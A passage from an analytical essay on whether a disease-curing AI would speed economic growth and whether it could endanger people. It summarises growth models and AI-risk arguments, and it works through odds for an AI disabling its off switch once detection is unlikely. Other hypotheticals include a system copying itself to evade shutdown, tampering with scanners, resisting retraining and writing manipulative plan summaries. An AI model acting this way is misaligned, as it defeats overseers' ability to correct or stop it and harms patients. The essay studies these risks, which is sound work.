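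In the fast scenario, machines in every industry improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. The model reaches a singularity shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. The scenario's starting rate is already more than twice the 2% that the United States has averaged, so its dates may be more useful for estimating how long an acceleration would take than for predicting when it would happen.

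Jones presented somewhat higher figures in May 2026. Growth at the last marked point was 3.0% instead of 2.9% in the slow scenario, and 13.0% instead of 9.6% in the fast one.

In the long run, growth and workers' share of income depend on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, growth explodes at either speed. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls below today's rate, to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Machines are then so abundant that they earn almost nothing, and nearly all income goes to workers, the reverse of the outcome under full automation. In an intermediate case, the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and workers keep a little under two-thirds of income indefinitely.

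In this in-between case, a single number determines whether growth explodes:

feedback strength ≈ (yearly improvement of people + automation rate ÷ (1−σ)) ÷ initial growth of output

Growth explodes if the result is above 1. The formula gives about 2 for the fast scenario and (0.5% + 1.43 × 1.7%) ÷ 3%, or about 1, for the slow scenario. The model's exact value for the slow scenario is 0.95, which is very close to the threshold. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 brings its result to about 1.3. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in their January draft, and growth did explode there.

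However, crossing the threshold makes surprisingly little difference to anyone now alive. Even in the January draft, income in 2060 was only 19% above the trend. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk they gave that February, says explosive growth is delayed by 75 years. The March version added the scenario that ends before 2060. It differs from the slow scenario in how fast machines improve, and most of the disagreement about this century is about that speed.

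It isn't obvious which scenario fits a world with a disease-curing system. The slow scenario extrapolates from 70 years in which no machine could do research by itself, so assuming that the system exists already departs from that scenario. But the fast scenario requires rapid progress in every trade, including plumbing and elder care, and a machine that can invent drugs does not guarantee that progress.

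### Work that needs hands

Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people will probably still do for several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Most of these need a body. They explain the pattern with Moravec's paradox, the 1988 observation that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. Evolution refined human sight, balance and dexterity over millions of years, but it never selected for the ability to solve equations.

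A disease-curing system would fit the paradox, because it could work out what drives a tumour long before any robot could calm a frightened patient. In Korinek and colleagues' model, physical tasks also slow the discovery of new ideas, so faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. They say this estimate is probably too low because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

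Two recent cases suggest how long the last tasks can take to automate. Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the US military research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for them. He also notes that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said medical schools should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, and a radiologist who does it faster has more time for the other parts. Jones contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers, whose pay would fall because a self-driving car does nearly everything they do.

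### Work that somebody has to check

An answer is of limited use to someone who cannot tell whether it is right. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the need to check AI's work will come to limit growth. The cost of having AI do the work falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking it depends on human time, which doesn't get cheaper. They point out that the first AI products to catch on produced output that a person can judge in seconds, such as chat, pictures and short pieces of code.

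Suppose one engineer takes ten hours to design a footbridge and another takes two hours to check the design. If AI does the designing instantly and both engineers become checkers, they can complete six times as many designs as before in the same total hours of work. A more capable AI could not raise that limit while each design still needs two hours of human checking.

The supply of checkers may even shrink. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that automates its junior jobs also stops training the people who could later supervise the AI. When experts write down what they know, their notes become training data for the AI that replaces them. Catalini and colleagues warn that using a second AI to check the first creates false confidence, because an AI with the same blind spots will miss the same mistakes.

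The argument has a gap, which is that people can decide not to check. Catalini and colleagues in fact expect many firms to skip it, because a firm keeps the profit from unchecked work while other people bear much of the risk. Output would then grow quickly while hidden faults piled up. So the need for checking slows the economy only where laws, insurers or cautious customers insist on it. (Medicine insists through clinical trials.)

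A disease-curing system could also earn some trust. After fifty of its cures had worked, patients would have good reason to try the next one, but they would still know very little about whether a bridge it designed would be safe.

### Adoption is slower than invention

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people take much longer to adopt a technology than to invent it. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil places them among "the patient", who expect AI to change work gradually over several decades or more. The opposing group, "the alarmed", which includes Amodei and Korinek, expects large and rapid effects that are bad for workers.

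The slow adoption of electricity supports the view that economic change would be gradual. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, but factories did not finish switching to electric power until the 1940s, according to Senate testimony by Rinehart (2026). The testimony quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called the electrified factory "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* argues that earlier technologies appeared in economic data years or decades late, after firms had reorganised their work around them.

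A general system might shorten this delay by doing some of the reorganising. Unlike an electric motor, a machine able to run a drug programme could probably redraw the factory's floor plan and train the staff. It would still need other people's consent to change a union agreement or build on a neighbour's land, and having more intelligence available does not shorten that kind of delay.

Slow adoption is a weaker objection than the other two in one respect. A hospital that adopts AI ten years late still adopts it, so the delay changes the date of the transformation and not its eventual size. Jones seems to agree. He expects AI to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. (He also warns that the harms may not wait for the benefits.)

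### Why some critics expect much faster change

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) observes that the Jones and Tonetti model contains little specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. Coey was answering the January draft, but nearly all his objections also apply to the March version.

His best objection is that the model assumes new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas people would direct research at whatever was limiting production, because that would be most profitable. The owner of a disease-curing system, for example, would ask for a robot electrician before a better spreadsheet. One reply is that firms had the same incentive from 1950 to 2023 and still automated only about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. But those firms had only human researchers.

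Coey also questions the assumption that people and machines never share a task. A nurse with good AI advice might look after more patients, so AI would make people more productive at the tasks they still do. This matters a great deal because, if some tasks stay human forever, growth in the model ends up at the rate at which people improve. Jones and Tonetti set that rate at 0.5% a year "via introspection", so it is a guess, though it fits their data.

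Coey also suggests separating ideas about AI from all other ideas, so that AI can improve itself faster than the economy improves; allowing AI to change how research effort turns into ideas; and adding a stock of "digital workers" that grows with investment in AI. The last of these may not change much, because the model already treats software that does a task as a machine, and what matters is how many tasks it can do and how quickly it improves. Coey concedes that proposing extensions is much easier than building them. His objections are good reasons to think the forecasts might be too low, but they aren't enough to estimate by how much.

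On the blog Bayesian Investor, the author expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with the 13% he reads off Jones's fast scenario for the same year. He accepts most of the model but disputes one input, the date when robots can do general work as well as a typical person. He expects this around 2030, while the slow scenario implies the 2040s or later. He argues that once human labour is no longer a weak link, the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks stops mattering, and growth depends on other limits such as energy.

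He points out that the model's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many kinds of task. He also cites the research group METR, which has found that the length of the tasks AI can complete is rising rapidly. This is good evidence about intellectual work, and a disease-curing system would presumably be further along the same trend. His claim that the pattern carries over to physical work is doubtful. He thinks that robot software now learns about as well as people do and mainly needs more data and computing power, and that the remaining problems are ordinary hardware engineering. Self-driving cars are a reason for doubt, because their engineers also spent many years on problems that looked ordinary.

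Another of his points holds even if the robots arrive late. Some tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list, such as professional sport and perhaps dementia care, are not needed to build more machines. In the model, every task is essential to all output, but an industrial explosion could perhaps go ahead while kindergartens stayed much as they are.

### What the evidence shows so far

The economic data do not yet strongly favour either side. Korinek and colleagues report that AI has had fairly small effects on the US labour market, even as its use has grown rapidly. They say the effects may stay small or may only just be starting. Their scenarios hardly differ before 2028, so small effects in 2026 are compatible with all of them, including the one in which growth reaches 15%.

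In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas originally wrote that the gains found in studies of individual workers had not reached the national statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, Imas changed this assessment and now sees signs of gains from AI. But this is one economist's interpretation of a single revision, and productivity can rise for many other reasons. Brookings advises scepticism about even the most robust early findings on AI and jobs.

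Investment suggests a larger change. According to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter worked out how much growth would justify technology companies' spending on data centres. They find the companies are acting as if productivity in the AI sector will rise by 170%. The sector would then grow to between 8% and 39% of the economy, and GDP by 2030 would be between 5 and 58 percentage points higher. These figures reflect what the companies believe, and companies have built too much before.

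AI's share of income would be a better test than spending on AI. If σ is well below 1, that share should fall as AI gets cheaper, as it did for computers. If the share instead rises towards the Wachters' range while AI's price keeps falling, then either AI replaces other inputs more easily than Jones and Tonetti assume, or it is taking over new tasks much faster than 2% a year. Either result would support the optimists. A flat or falling share, while AI was plainly getting better at research and programming, would be strong evidence for weak links.

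Robots will provide another test. If general-purpose robots can rewire an old house by the early 2030s, the slow scenario is probably wrong. If they still work mainly in demonstrations and warehouses, Bayesian Investor's forecast for 2040 will look very doubtful. It should also be possible by then to tell the scenarios apart by their growth rates, since 6% a year is very different from 2%.

Higher pay for electricians would be weak evidence that wiring is a lasting bottleneck, because employers would also bid up pay in the last few years before a robot could do the job. We may not be able to tell from any data this century whether some tasks will stay human forever, because in the slow scenario the economy's paths with and without full automation are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

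## The case that the system could endanger people while carrying out the request

A disease-curing system could kill a great many people even if it barely changed economic growth. The main support for Premise 4 is a set of four arguments that the system could do so while working on exactly what someone had asked for, even if the user had no malice and the system had no hatred of humans. Each argument can start from a request to cure cancer.

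### The misstated request

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagines people asking a very capable system to find a cure for cancer as soon as possible. Within hours it has read the medical literature and come up with millions of untested compounds. It then gives tumours to every living person because this is the fastest way to test the compounds.

Giving everyone cancer would be monstrous, but it would spare the system a long wait for trial patients. Suppose the system has a million promising compounds and tests each on 500 patients, the number in the daraxonrasib trial. It would need 500 million patients. The World Health Organization's cancer agency estimates that about 20 million people developed cancer in 2022, so at that rate the trials would need every new patient in the world for 25 years.

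Russell argues that a request specifies only a few things. If a system can get slightly more of what the request specifies by changing something it leaves out, the system will make the change, and will often push it to an extreme. Here the request specifies a cure and a deadline, but not the health of people who don't have cancer.

Adding a ban on harming anyone to the request would have ruled out daraxonrasib, since nearly all the participants in its early trials had side effects. The request could instead allow harm to people who consent, but the system would then have a reason to frighten them into consenting. A rule against frightening people might stop doctors from telling patients the truth.

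Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained in 2007 why such repairs never end. His essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device that keeps resetting time until a chosen event happens. Your mother is inside a burning building, and you ask the device to get her far away from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body out. You could add that she must be alive, but she might then survive with terrible injuries. People care about many things in a rescue that they never think to state, and a device that protects only what they state will sacrifice the rest. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if whatever grants it already shares the wisher's standards, in which case the wording hardly matters.

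This argument can look dated, because language models can explain why nobody who asks for a cancer cure wants extra tumours. In a note he later added to the essay, Yudkowsky denied that it was ever about whether a machine could understand what people want. He said the difficulty is building a machine that acts on that understanding. He is right to separate the two, but then Russell's system is dangerous only if it follows the literal words of a request despite understanding what the person meant. The example alone does not explain why anybody would end up with such a system.

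One bad request also would not necessarily be fatal, because the owners could switch the system off and rephrase the request when the first tumours appeared in healthy people.

### Money, computers and staying switched on

Switching the system off might not be easy. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, gather resources, improve themselves and keep others from changing their aims, almost regardless of what those aims were. In his example, even a robot designed only to play chess would resist being turned off unless its designers took great care, because it couldn't win games while off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed a similar list in *Superintelligence* (2014). Researchers call these instrumental goals because achieving them helps with almost any other goal.

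A system asked to cure cancer would have reason to acquire computers to run more simulations and money to buy laboratories. It would also have reason to avoid being switched off, even without any fear of death, because it couldn't continue the research while off. Russell makes the same point about a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it if switched off.

The strength of this argument depends on the odds. Suppose the system has a 90% chance of curing cancer if it keeps running, and people have a 20% chance of finding a cure without it. The system estimates a 5% chance that its owners will switch it off. If it leaves the switch alone, the chance of a cure is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 86.5%. If it could disable the switch with no risk, the chance would be 90%.

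But the owners might catch the system trying to disable its off switch and shut it down. If they would catch it one time in ten, the chance of a cure falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 83%, and the system does better to leave the switch alone. If they would catch it one time in a hundred, the chance is 89.3%, and it does better to disable the switch. So a system might cooperate while it was weak and stop once it was strong, even if its aim never changed. Its good behaviour early on would then be poor evidence of how it would behave later.

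The argument assumes a system that aims for the success of the whole project and gives little weight to anything else. A system that only tried to answer the current question well would gain nothing from having another laboratory or from still running tomorrow.

### A dangerous plan without a dangerous planner

That seems to be a reason to build only tools, which would give their plans to people. Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) argues that even this may not be safe. Raemon, who writes under that name on the forum LessWrong, presents the argument as a lightly fictionalised conversation with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. The argument goes roughly as follows.

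1. Imagine a list of all the possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work.
2. Most plans near the top involve acquiring resources, because hard projects need them. They also involve something that picks actions for their consequences. (Wentworth calls this "consequentialism", but he doesn't mean the theory in ethics.)
3. Human values are complicated, so describing them takes a great deal of information. Describing a process that picks actions for their consequences takes much less.
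4. Most of the plans that work therefore acquire resources in ways that ignore human values.

Nothing on this list has goals, but a plan could still cause harm once somebody followed it. For example, it might include instructions to rent some servers, run a certain program and give it a budget. Wentworth thinks the problem lies in how hard it is to search for a good plan, whether or not the system doing the search has goals of its own.

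Raemon warns that people screening the plans might not recognise a bad one, and might have to read a huge number before they reached a good one. Commenters under the dialogue disagreed about how much the number matters. Picking one plan in a hundred takes about 7 bits of information, while picking one in ten billion takes about 33, which doesn't sound much worse. One commenter argued that if people can tell good plans from bad, developers can train a model to imitate their judgements and use it to guide the search.

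Another person replied that judging plans takes time. Even if one plan in 100 million were good, a person who spent ten hours on each would need about 100,000 years to find it. This overstates the difficulty, because people can compare two bad plans and reward the better one, so the search can improve long before it finds a good plan. Researchers have used comparisons like these to train a system to do a backflip.

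Mistakes are the more serious problem. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve one harmful plan in a million. If there are 100 harmful plans for every good one, they approve about 10,000 good plans for each harmful one. With 10⁵⁰ harmful plans for every good one, they approve 10⁴⁴ harmful plans for each good one. A second check helps, but much less if it misses the same things as the first.

### What counts as a plan

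Whether harmful plans outnumber good ones by so much depends on what the search covers. If the system can only name a mixture of chemicals to inject into a patient, the mixture could in principle contain microscopic robots that seize power and use it to fund cancer research. But as one commenter points out, this would need an enormous number of parts to work together, so such mixtures are probably much rarer than ordinary cures. A harmful mixture would more likely kill the patient along with the cancer. If the system instead writes a program for somebody to run on a server, the program has to gain some influence over the world before it can treat anyone, and gaining more is then a small step.

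Another commenter suggests searching through every arrangement of 100 atoms and simulating each one in a simple test environment. A drug that made people worry less about AI would have no advantage in this search, because the simulation contains no people.

These examples weaken the argument considerably when the system only prints the recipe for a molecule. They weaken it much less when the system runs the whole project, because its plans would include payments, contracts and instructions to hospitals. Curing any disease on request will sometimes require more than a molecule.

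Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave another reason to expect plans to contain planners. He argued that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan in advance. If a project needs 40 experiments in a row and each has three possible results, a complete plan must cover 3⁴⁰, or about 12 billion billion, cases. The instruction "do some science and respond to what you find" is far shorter, but somebody or something then has to do the science.

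Soares therefore expects one of four results from a system that only answers questions:

- It finds no plan.
- It runs out of time or memory.
- It returns a plan that includes running another reasoning system.
- It needs a steady supply of new observations and returns one action at a time, which people can't easily interpret.

The first two would be useless. With the others, people would be trusting a reasoning system to act in the world, even if humans did the physical work. Soares added that cancer may be an exception, because a lot of fast trial and error might be enough to cure it.

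His argument is also compatible with humans doing some of the reasoning. The plan could be "run these ten experiments and come back", with scientists deciding what to do in between. This would be slower, and its safety would depend on whether the scientists understood the next batch of instructions.

### Ngo's nine tasks

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, answered the dialogue by asking what would happen if one replaced "cure cancer" throughout with each of these tasks:

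- A: win a chess game against a grandmaster
- B: write a Shakespeare-level poem
- C: solve the Riemann hypothesis
- D: found a billion-dollar company
- E: cure cancer
- F: found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- G: take over the USA
- H: solve the alignment problem (make AI systems pursue the aims people intend)
- I: take over the galaxy

The argument has the same structure for each task, but it clearly fails for chess, since programs beat grandmasters without acquiring anything. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem and guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to suppose that it worked for the galaxy. Something other than the argument's structure must therefore determine which tasks are dangerous, and the dialogue never states whether curing cancer is one of them.

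Humans need a lot of initiative to cure cancer, but Ngo doubts that we can infer much about machines from this, because evolution shaped us for other things and we are bad at many kinds of abstract thinking. Fairly simple programs beat us at chess for that reason, and perhaps systems with much less initiative than ours could also beat us at curing cancer. He found it suspicious that Yudkowsky draws his line so that the tasks beyond it are ones Einstein can do but most people can't.

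One commenter answered that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is both. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Building a company is hard and involves customers, rivals and governments, so it probably takes a dangerous system. Even the poem worried some people, because manipulating readers into praising a poem might be easier than writing a great one.

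Ngo said this all made sense except why danger should begin with the first systems able to do tasks this hard, instead of tasks half as hard or ten times as hard. Nobody in the discussion had a number. One commenter suggested that a task is hard enough to be dangerous once any system able to do it could also think of ways to betray its makers. A simple program might make a billion dollars by trading shares, but a firm that sells a real product against strong competitors has to outwit them, and it is a fairly small step from there to outwitting people in general.

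Other commenters argued that even asking a system to win at chess is unsafe if the system is powerful enough, because it might drug the grandmaster. Ngo agreed, but he was asking how much initiative the *first* system able to do each task would need. A very powerful system with aims of its own might do terrible things when asked for almost anything, so we can learn little from its behaviour about the danger of asking for a cancer cure in particular.

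Ngo hoped that the first systems to do groundbreaking science would be much better at science than at taking over the world. He noted that humans took over the world without first solving the Riemann hypothesis, because human intelligence is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. A machine could have the opposite strengths. He accepted that this hope would eventually fail, once systems were so capable that they could take over easily even though it wasn't what they were best at.

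### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

AI has since reached one of the tasks on Ngo's list. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread along the number line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He used an unreleased version, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

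The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that no human could read it all. A day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the Riemann hypothesis and not a similar-looking statement, and several checking programs in different languages had accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors.

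The proof is very likely correct, but mathematicians do not yet understand it. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and expects that the proof will be arduous for people to understand. The institute offers $1 million for a solution but hasn't decided whether to award the prize, according to its president.

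This is some evidence for Ngo. Humans took over the world long before anyone proved the Riemann hypothesis, but Claude helped prove it without taking over the world. Claude is also a general language model, so the proof did not depend on a program that could do only mathematics. But we can learn little from this case about how much initiative the task required, because Alpöge worked with Claude throughout. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) does, however, quote a note in which he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

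The evidence carries over to cancer only in part, because a cure is much harder to check. Computers could test the proof within a day without acting on the outside world, whereas a treatment has to be tested in patients, and some harms take years to appear. A commenter on Ngo's list had predicted that this difference would matter more than difficulty. People can confine a system to legal chess moves or valid proof steps and easily verify that it has stayed within them, but they have no such test for a plan to found a company.

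Even a proof isn't perfectly isolated from the outside world. This one arrived as a computer program of 17 million lines, so the Lean and Mathlib communities ran the final checks on an inert copy in case the original contained malicious code. They reported none, but they could not have ruled it out by reading the whole program.

### What a system learns to want

In Russell's example, a machine takes its aim from the words of a request. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers have even less control than this, because nobody knows how to put a chosen aim into a modern AI system. Developers train a system by repeatedly adjusting a huge collection of numbers so that its outputs score better. They can measure its behavior during training but can't choose the aims it ends up with.

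Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but it did so by giving them a taste for sweetness. For most of history this worked equally well, because sweet foods contained energy. Then chemists invented sucralose, which people bought because it tastes sweet and supplies almost no energy. Similarly, evolution's "training" rewarded having children but produced people who often want sex without conceiving, so they use contraception.

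The same could happen with a system trained on cancer cases. Suppose its developers reward it whenever a patient's scan comes back clear. The system would score well whether its goal was patients' survival, clear scans, its graders' approval, or some strange mixture of things that humans have no word for. In each case, it would recommend the same treatments during training. If it later gained control of hospitals and its goal was clear scans, it might find it easier to alter the scanners than to cure patients. Whatever its goal, people who might retrain it would be an obstacle, so preventing retraining would be an instrumental goal.

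Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a system that becomes skilled will, in some sense, come to want things. Training on long and difficult projects rewards a system for getting around obstacles. A system that keeps getting around them will behave as though it wants the result, whether or not it feels anything.

The comparison with evolution has weak points. Evolution has no foresight and involves no check on what its creatures want, while developers can test a system in unusual situations and retrain it if they dislike what they see. This works only if the system's goals show in its behavior during the tests. Humans are also a less frightening example than the argument needs. A commenter on Raemon's dialogue observes that evolution selected by one fixed standard, but the people it produced change their aims in response to others. Someone who becomes a vegan at 31 was not pursuing a lifelong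 goal of eating meat before then. People are good at planning and have complicated values, yet they harm one another much less than a simple version of the theory would predict.

Even so, the examples of sweeteners and contraception show that training for one thing can produce a desire for another. It is much less clear that an AI would end up with desires bad enough, and enough power, to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is close to certain if anybody builds superhuman AI with methods like today's, but Premise 4 requires only that it be a real possibility.

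### Is "intelligence" one thing?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the case for existential risk from AI uses the word "intelligence" inconsistently. Their paper *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021) examines two claims that the case relies on. One is that AI may become so much more intelligent than humans that we lose control of it. The other is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal.

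According to Müller and Cannon, the claim about losing control requires *general* intelligence, the full range of human abilities, including the ability to think about goals and ask whether they are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. Either "intelligence" means different things in the two claims, and they can't be combined, or it means the same thing in both, and at least one of them is false.

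This applies directly to the disease-curing system, which is a general system if Premises 1 and 2 hold. Such a system could surely consider whether giving everybody cancer was a good idea, and it would be odd for it to run the world's best research programme without doing so.

In 2021, the mathematician Olle Häggström published a reply defending the standard argument against the charge. The best answer is that a system can question a goal without having a reason to give it up. When it considers whether to keep its goal, it has to judge by some standard, and that standard may be the goal itself. A system whose only goal was clear scans could explain well why patients matter more than scans, yet keep its goal because changing it would lead to fewer clear scans. Similarly, a person can follow every step of an argument for giving away most of their money and still keep it.

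Whether this answer works depends partly on an old dispute in philosophy. Some philosophers think that anyone who understands that an act is wrong must have some motive to avoid it. If they are right, and machines can understand such truths, then more intelligent machines might have better goals. But that motive could be weak, and a stronger one could easily override it, as often happens in people.

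The objection also doesn't apply to some of the arguments it is meant to answer. Wentworth's argument about plans doesn't depend on what the system wants, so it doesn't rely on the orthogonality thesis. The argument about learned aims requires only that training might produce one bad combination of ability and goals, which is a much weaker claim than that every combination is possible. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that AI with merely instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

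### Do random aims lead to power?

J. Dmitri Gallow, also a philosopher, questions the argument from instrumental goals. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he supposes that a superintelligent machine's desires are random and uses decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, to work out how it would tend to act. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more options later. He does not find a similar tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources or staying in existence. He concludes that instrumental goals give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building such a machine.

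Whether a machine with random desires would prefer to stay on can depend on how many outcomes staying on makes available. If it must choose between being off and one other outcome, it is equally likely to prefer either. If staying on would instead let it choose later among nine different outcomes, each of the ten outcomes, including being off, is equally likely to be its favourite, so it would prefer to stay on nine times out of ten.

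Defenders of instrumental goals can reply that a tendency to keep options open is most of what their argument needs, since that is usually why money, computers and staying switched on matter. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who has proved theorems about power-seeking, commented under Raemon's dialogue that for goals about a system's entire history, this tendency can grow exponentially with the complexity of the system's surroundings. But another commenter warned that his results depend heavily on how probability is assigned to the possible goals. There are so many possible goals that a claim about "most goals" means little without a stated way to count them.

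Power is also useful to the system only when it faces opposition or scarcity. If other people or machines had exactly the same goal and could achieve it just as well, the system would have no reason to protect itself. This is why the earlier example assumed that people had only a 20% chance of curing cancer on their own. If the figure had been 90%, the system would have gained nothing by disabling its switch.

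Unlike the desires in Gallow's calculation, a trained system's desires wouldn't be random. A developer who wants cures will train the system to succeed at long projects, where money, equipment and uninterrupted work help. That makes instrumental goals more likely than they would be for random desires. But the same developer will also penalise theft, deception and tampering with switches. So we can't judge from Gallow's calculation or Bostrom's list how dangerous a disease-curing system would be. The danger depends on which of these lessons the system learns more thoroughly, and on whether it still follows them when nobody can catch it.

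## The case that the system would simply do what it is asked

People who expect a disease-curing system to be safe usually say that it would simply do what somebody asked. This can mean at least four things:

- It obeys the words of the request.
- It obeys the intention behind the request.
- It only answers, and leaves all action to people.
- It stops when somebody tells it to.

A system can do some of these and not others. Suppose a hospital asks for a cure for pancreatic cancer. Russell's system, which gives people tumours so that it can test its compounds faster, follows the words of the request but not the intention, though it might still stop when told to. Another system might only print recipes, including one for a drug that clears the tumours but destroys the liver ten years later, and give no warning because nobody asked about liver damage. That system would take no action itself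 and would stop on command, but it would not have done what the hospital meant.

Or imagine a system that understands perfectly what the hospital wants. An official orders it to shut down a week before the cure is ready, so it copies itself to another computer and finishes the job. The patients get exactly what they hoped for, from a machine that nobody can switch off. (Whether it obeyed the intention depends on whether we count the hospital's wish in January or the official's order in June.)

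Hardly anyone defends obedience to the words alone, for reasons that Russell's example makes plain. The other three properties all have serious defenders.

### A tool that shows its plans

In 2012, years before he wrote about PASTA or AI defeating humanity, Karnofsky made the best-known case for a system that only answers questions. It appeared in his critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. His example is Google Maps, which scores routes for distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick anyone.

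Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents by their instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, describing the action, its likely intermediate effects, and other actions that also score well.

For pancreatic cancer, a tool might rank a thousand compounds by predicted survival and list the side effects of the best ten. An agent would order the best one from a supplier. The tool is instructed only to calculate and report, not to make patients live longer. Karnofsky therefore thinks it is a mistake to say the tool wants anything, and he sees no reason to expect a deceptive report.

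He also thought that general AI would take this form by default, because nearly all software can. Even Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could have displayed its best candidate answers with a score for each. He thought, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves considering possible actions and scoring them before taking any. If programmers can separate those steps from the action, they can build a system that scores actions without taking them.

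Some objected to Karnofsky that a tool may need new data, and that collecting data is an action. He replied that the tool could print which experiment to run and why. Once this had gone well for a while, he said, people could let it run some kinds of experiment without their approval. Others expected general AI to come from programs that rewrite themselves. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool.

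The remaining objection was that somebody would build an agent anyway, to get ahead of rivals. Karnofsky thought that a programmer this reckless would also ignore any theory of safe AI, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching such agents. This concedes a good deal, because in his own sketch of a tool, the final line of the program reports the best action, and changing that line could turn the tool into an agent.

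### What the short description leaves out

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky answered that a tool sounds safe mainly because it is described in English. To build one, programmers would have to supply four things that the description takes for granted: an understanding of what the user wants, a model of how the world works, a way to find good plans without checking every one, and a way to explain the chosen plan. Each could go wrong in a tool much as it could in an agent.

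Finding a good plan is often harder than scoring one. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. Finding a good drug is harder still. Rough estimates often put the number of possible small drug molecules at about 10⁶⁰, and a computer that scored a trillion of them every second would need about 10³⁰ times the age of the universe to score them all. So a tool can search only a small part of the possibilities, and its answer depends on what is easy for it to find as well as on what the user asked for.

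Explaining the plan is also hard. Suppose the tool prints a DNA sequence and reports that the resulting protein cures cancer. Yudkowsky pointed out that people would have to take the answer on trust, because they could not confirm for themselves even that the protein would fold into the right shape. AlphaFold now predicts many such shapes, so his example has dated. Relying on trust is also less of a problem for drugs than for most plans, because doctors can test a drug without understanding it. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it acts. But a plan to reorganise every hospital in a country can't be tested on a small scale first, as a drug can in a trial of 500 patients.

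Requiring that people understand and accept the answer would make its effect on them part of what the program calculates. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that there is none and that death is near and certain. The patient despairs and commits suicide. This gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction come true, even though the program only answered a question.

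Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worried most that people would have to rely on a tool AI's summary of its own plans. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), he imagines that somebody asks a tool how to prevent human suffering. It offers two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases, and people choose the cures. But a real plan would look more like a list of laboratories to fund, emails to send and commands to type, and people would need the tool's summary to know what the plan would do. If developers score summaries by whether people later agree that they were accurate, the summary of a plan that ends by altering people's minds to make them agree would get a perfect score.

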